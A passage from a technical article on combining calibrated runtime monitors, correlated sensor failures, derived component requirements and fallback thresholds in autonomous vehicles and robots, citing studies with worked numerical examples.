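In the underwater simulation, the vehicle approaches the pipeline and has to turn sharply to stay between 10 m and 50 m from it. In about a third of the runs, a fin sticks and limits the turn. Ruchkin and colleagues recorded 194 runs, calibrated on half of them and tested on the other half, and repeated this with 20 random divisions. The monitors had to predict whether the vehicle would remain safe for the next 30 seconds:

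| Monitor | Expected calibration error | Largest overconfidence | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position and heading alone | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Motion and sensors alone | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Squared product | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

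AUC is the probability that a random safe case gets a higher confidence than a random unsafe one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors together with the true state of the assumptions. The other methods let a separate team develop and calibrate each monitor.

The weighted average is a poor rule for assumptions that must all hold. With equal weights, confidences of 1.0 and 0.2 average to 0.6, although the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.2. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence on average, but with n monitors the rule raises each output to the power n. For ten monitors at 0.99, this gives 0.37, although the probability that all ten assumptions hold is guaranteed to be at least 0.90.

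The product also improved predictions in the Mountain Car simulation, where its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18% of the time, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6% of the time.

These results support combining monitors to get an earlier or more reliable warning, but they don't support near-certain beliefs. The largest overconfidence, 0.18, is far above a δ of 0.01, and about 97 test runs are too few to confirm such a δ. The theoretical bound doesn't help either, because with the monitors' largest measured errors, 0.41 and 0.32, it allows an expected calibration error of more than 0.85.

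Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration made the underwater product conservative, with a largest overconfidence of −0.08, but raised its expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.31. For Mountain Car, the largest overconfidence stayed at 0.18 because one monitor's outputs above 0.9 became less conservative, so the adjustment failed in the range that matters most for near-certainty. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warnings rather than for final decisions about safety.

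### Confidence in the guarantee itself

A guarantee such as "safe with probability 0.99" can itself be wrong, so engineers must decide how to combine the probability it states with the probability that it is right. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous ferry that must keep its distance from floating objects. The guarantee should state how uncertain that distance is, and confidence in the guarantee is confidence that the stated uncertainty is right. The paper therefore recommends combining the components' uncertainties in a model of the ferry and using the safety argument only to justify trust in the result.

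*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* reports a lower limit on the probability of success separately from the confidence that the model behind that limit fits the new environment. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a waypoint despite noisy estimates of its position. The lower limit was 0.58, and in four unchanged environments the confidence in the model was between 0.65 and 0.78. Multiplying 0.58 by the highest confidence, 0.78, gives 0.45, although the vehicle succeeded in every run.

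Even 0.45 is generous, because the experiment took the median confidence over all regions of the state space, and the model may fit up to half of them less well. The confidence did respond to large changes, falling to zero in ten environments with a strong added error, where actual success fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts, which they couldn't clearly classify as inside or outside the model.

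### Why agreement between sensors can mislead

The last row of the table of combined confidences covers the case where one working component is enough. Independence makes a large difference there, which is the usual argument for redundant sensors. If two sensors each miss an obstacle 1% of the time and fail independently, they both miss it once in 10,000 cases. An engineer might conclude that a car can be very confident the road is clear when both sensors report no obstacle.

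Fog can invalidate this conclusion. Suppose thick fog affects 2% of drives. In fog, a camera and a LiDAR each miss half the obstacles, and in clear air each misses 1 in 1,000. Each sensor's overall miss rate is then 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both miss an obstacle about once in 8,300 cases. The true rate is

0.02 × 0.5² + 0.98 × 0.001² ≈ 0.5%

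or 1 in 200. The second sensor roughly halves the risk, although the multiplication suggests that it divides it by 90. This calculation still lets the sensors fail independently within the fog. If fog hides the same obstacles from both, they miss about 1 in 100 together, and the second sensor adds almost nothing.

The car can use the sensors' agreement if it can detect fog. In clear air, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in a million cases, but in fog they do so in one case out of four. A combined confidence should therefore account for the shared cause. Ruchkin and colleagues propose this for the pipeline vehicle's sonar. Murky water can make the sonar miss an obstacle, report a false one and misjudge distances, so they would use one probabilistic model for all of the sonar's assumptions.

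### Deriving a component's requirement from the system's

Engineers can also start with a limit for the whole system and work out what it demands of one component. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, require that a cost C, such as coming too close to another car, exceeds a threshold c with probability less than α. They describe the relationship between a component's stated uncertainty and its actual error by a quantity l, for example its calibration error. The system meets its requirement if

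Σ P(C > c | l) × P(l) < α

where the sum covers all levels of l. The first factor describes how well the later components cope with each level, and engineers estimate it from data. The inequality then limits the second factor, which is how often each level may occur.

Suppose α is 5%, and a tracker fails in 2% of cases when a detector's calibration error is small, 10% when it is moderate and 40% when it is large. If these levels occur in 80%, 15% and 5% of cases, the system fails 5.1% of the time, slightly above α. A better detector, with shares of 85%, 12% and 3%, reduces this to 4.1%. Engineers could instead improve the tracker. If its failure rates were 2%, 4% and 10%, the system would fail only 4.2% of the time even if the detector had moderate errors in 30% of cases and large ones in 20%.

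Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to a warning system for aircraft about to land. A camera network detects vehicles on the runway, and a tracker combines successive detections into a probability that a vehicle is there. A failure meant that this probability was off by more than 0.4. The simplest tracker used each confidence score directly, and its failure rate rose most sharply with the detector's calibration error. Two other trackers used the average and spread of recent scores, which made them less sensitive to miscalibration. The data came from only 12 landing scenarios, so the individual failure rates are rough estimates.

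An extended version from January 2026 also derives requirements for a driving system, using 12,452 cases from recorded traffic. A network predicts another car's path and gives an uncertainty for the prediction, and a planner keeps further away from that car when the uncertainty is high. If the driving is judged only on safety, the network may report high uncertainty often. If lane keeping and progress also count, high uncertainty has to be rarer. A second planner, which uses the uncertainty to weigh lane keeping against other goals, performed best at a medium uncertainty of about 0.5. The right uncertainty for a given error therefore depends on how the planner uses the uncertainty.

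The derived requirement may not hold for a new detector. Two detectors can have the same calibration error, but one might miss a vehicle in five scattered images and the other in five consecutive ones, and consecutive misses make tracking much harder. The method also assumes that the system's actions don't affect its later inputs, which is unrealistic for a car in traffic.

Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, derive requirements from fixed bounds instead of estimated probabilities. They calculate the quotient, the least restrictive requirement on a missing component that still ensures the whole system meets its own requirement. The missing component may rely on the system's stated conditions and on everything the other components guarantee. It must achieve the system's goal and satisfy everything the other components assume.

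Engineers designing one component easily forget the assumptions that the others depend on. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot must stay at least 0.40 m away from a worker. Its perception is accurate only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and laser scan to line up. A controller designed only to maintain that distance might turn the robot too fast and make the distance readings wrong. Tests that replace the perception software with a perfect substitute can't reveal this problem.

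The controller also has to allow for errors and delays. Suppose the measured distance can be 0.10 m too long and the latest reading is 0.2 seconds old. In that time, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s and a person approaching at 1.5 m/s get 0.40 m closer. The controller therefore has to keep the reported distance at 0.90 m or more.

### What to do when confidence falls

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common response, which is to monitor the proof's assumptions and switch to a simpler, verified controller when one fails. The system can also hand control to a person, slow down or end the mission. The backup must not depend on the assumption that has failed. If murky water has made the sonar unreliable, a second controller that steers by the same sonar is no safer.

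The vehicle's software therefore has to identify which assumption is in doubt. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) compare the outputs of a car's camera, LiDAR and sensor fusion software, then look for the smallest set of faults that would explain any disagreement. If LiDAR and fusion agree but the camera contradicts both, that set contains only a camera fault. In realistic scenarios in a driving simulator, their monitors gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident, and usually ran in less than five milliseconds. But if fog hides an obstacle from every sensor, the outputs agree, so the comparison finds no fault.

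Some responses to low confidence concern the safety argument more than the current journey. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes reopening a safety goal for review when its confidence score falls below a threshold. Such a review can lead engineers to correct a wrong assumption, but it is too slow to prevent a collision seconds away.

The threshold for an immediate response depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If losing the underwater vehicle is 200 times as bad as abandoning its mission, the vehicle should give up once the probability of loss exceeds about 0.5%. Suppose confidence in the assumptions is 0.98 and the vehicle survives only 6% of violations. The probability of loss is then 0.02 × 0.94, or 1.9%, so it should stop. If it survived 95% of violations, the probability would be only 0.1%, and it should continue. A monitor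 that treats every violated assumption as a danger would abandon the mission in both cases. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, so many can't support this comparison.

False alarms can also outnumber real ones. Suppose a monitor checks the assumptions every second, and they are violated in 0.1% of checks. If it detects 95% of the violations and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, it will raise about 36 false alarms an hour, more than ten for each real one. Waiting for several alarms in a row would filter out many of the false ones but also delay the response, as the one-second wait in Uber's test car did.

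Ruchkin and colleagues call false alarms safe and missed alarms unsafe. This is reasonable if the vehicle can surface and wait, but an unnecessary stop is also dangerous for a car in fast traffic. In Deglurkar and colleagues' runway system, the most cautious tracker lowered the miss rate from 21.7% to 20.4% compared with a tracker that ignored the detector's confidence, but raised the false-positive rate from 4.8% to 7.9%.
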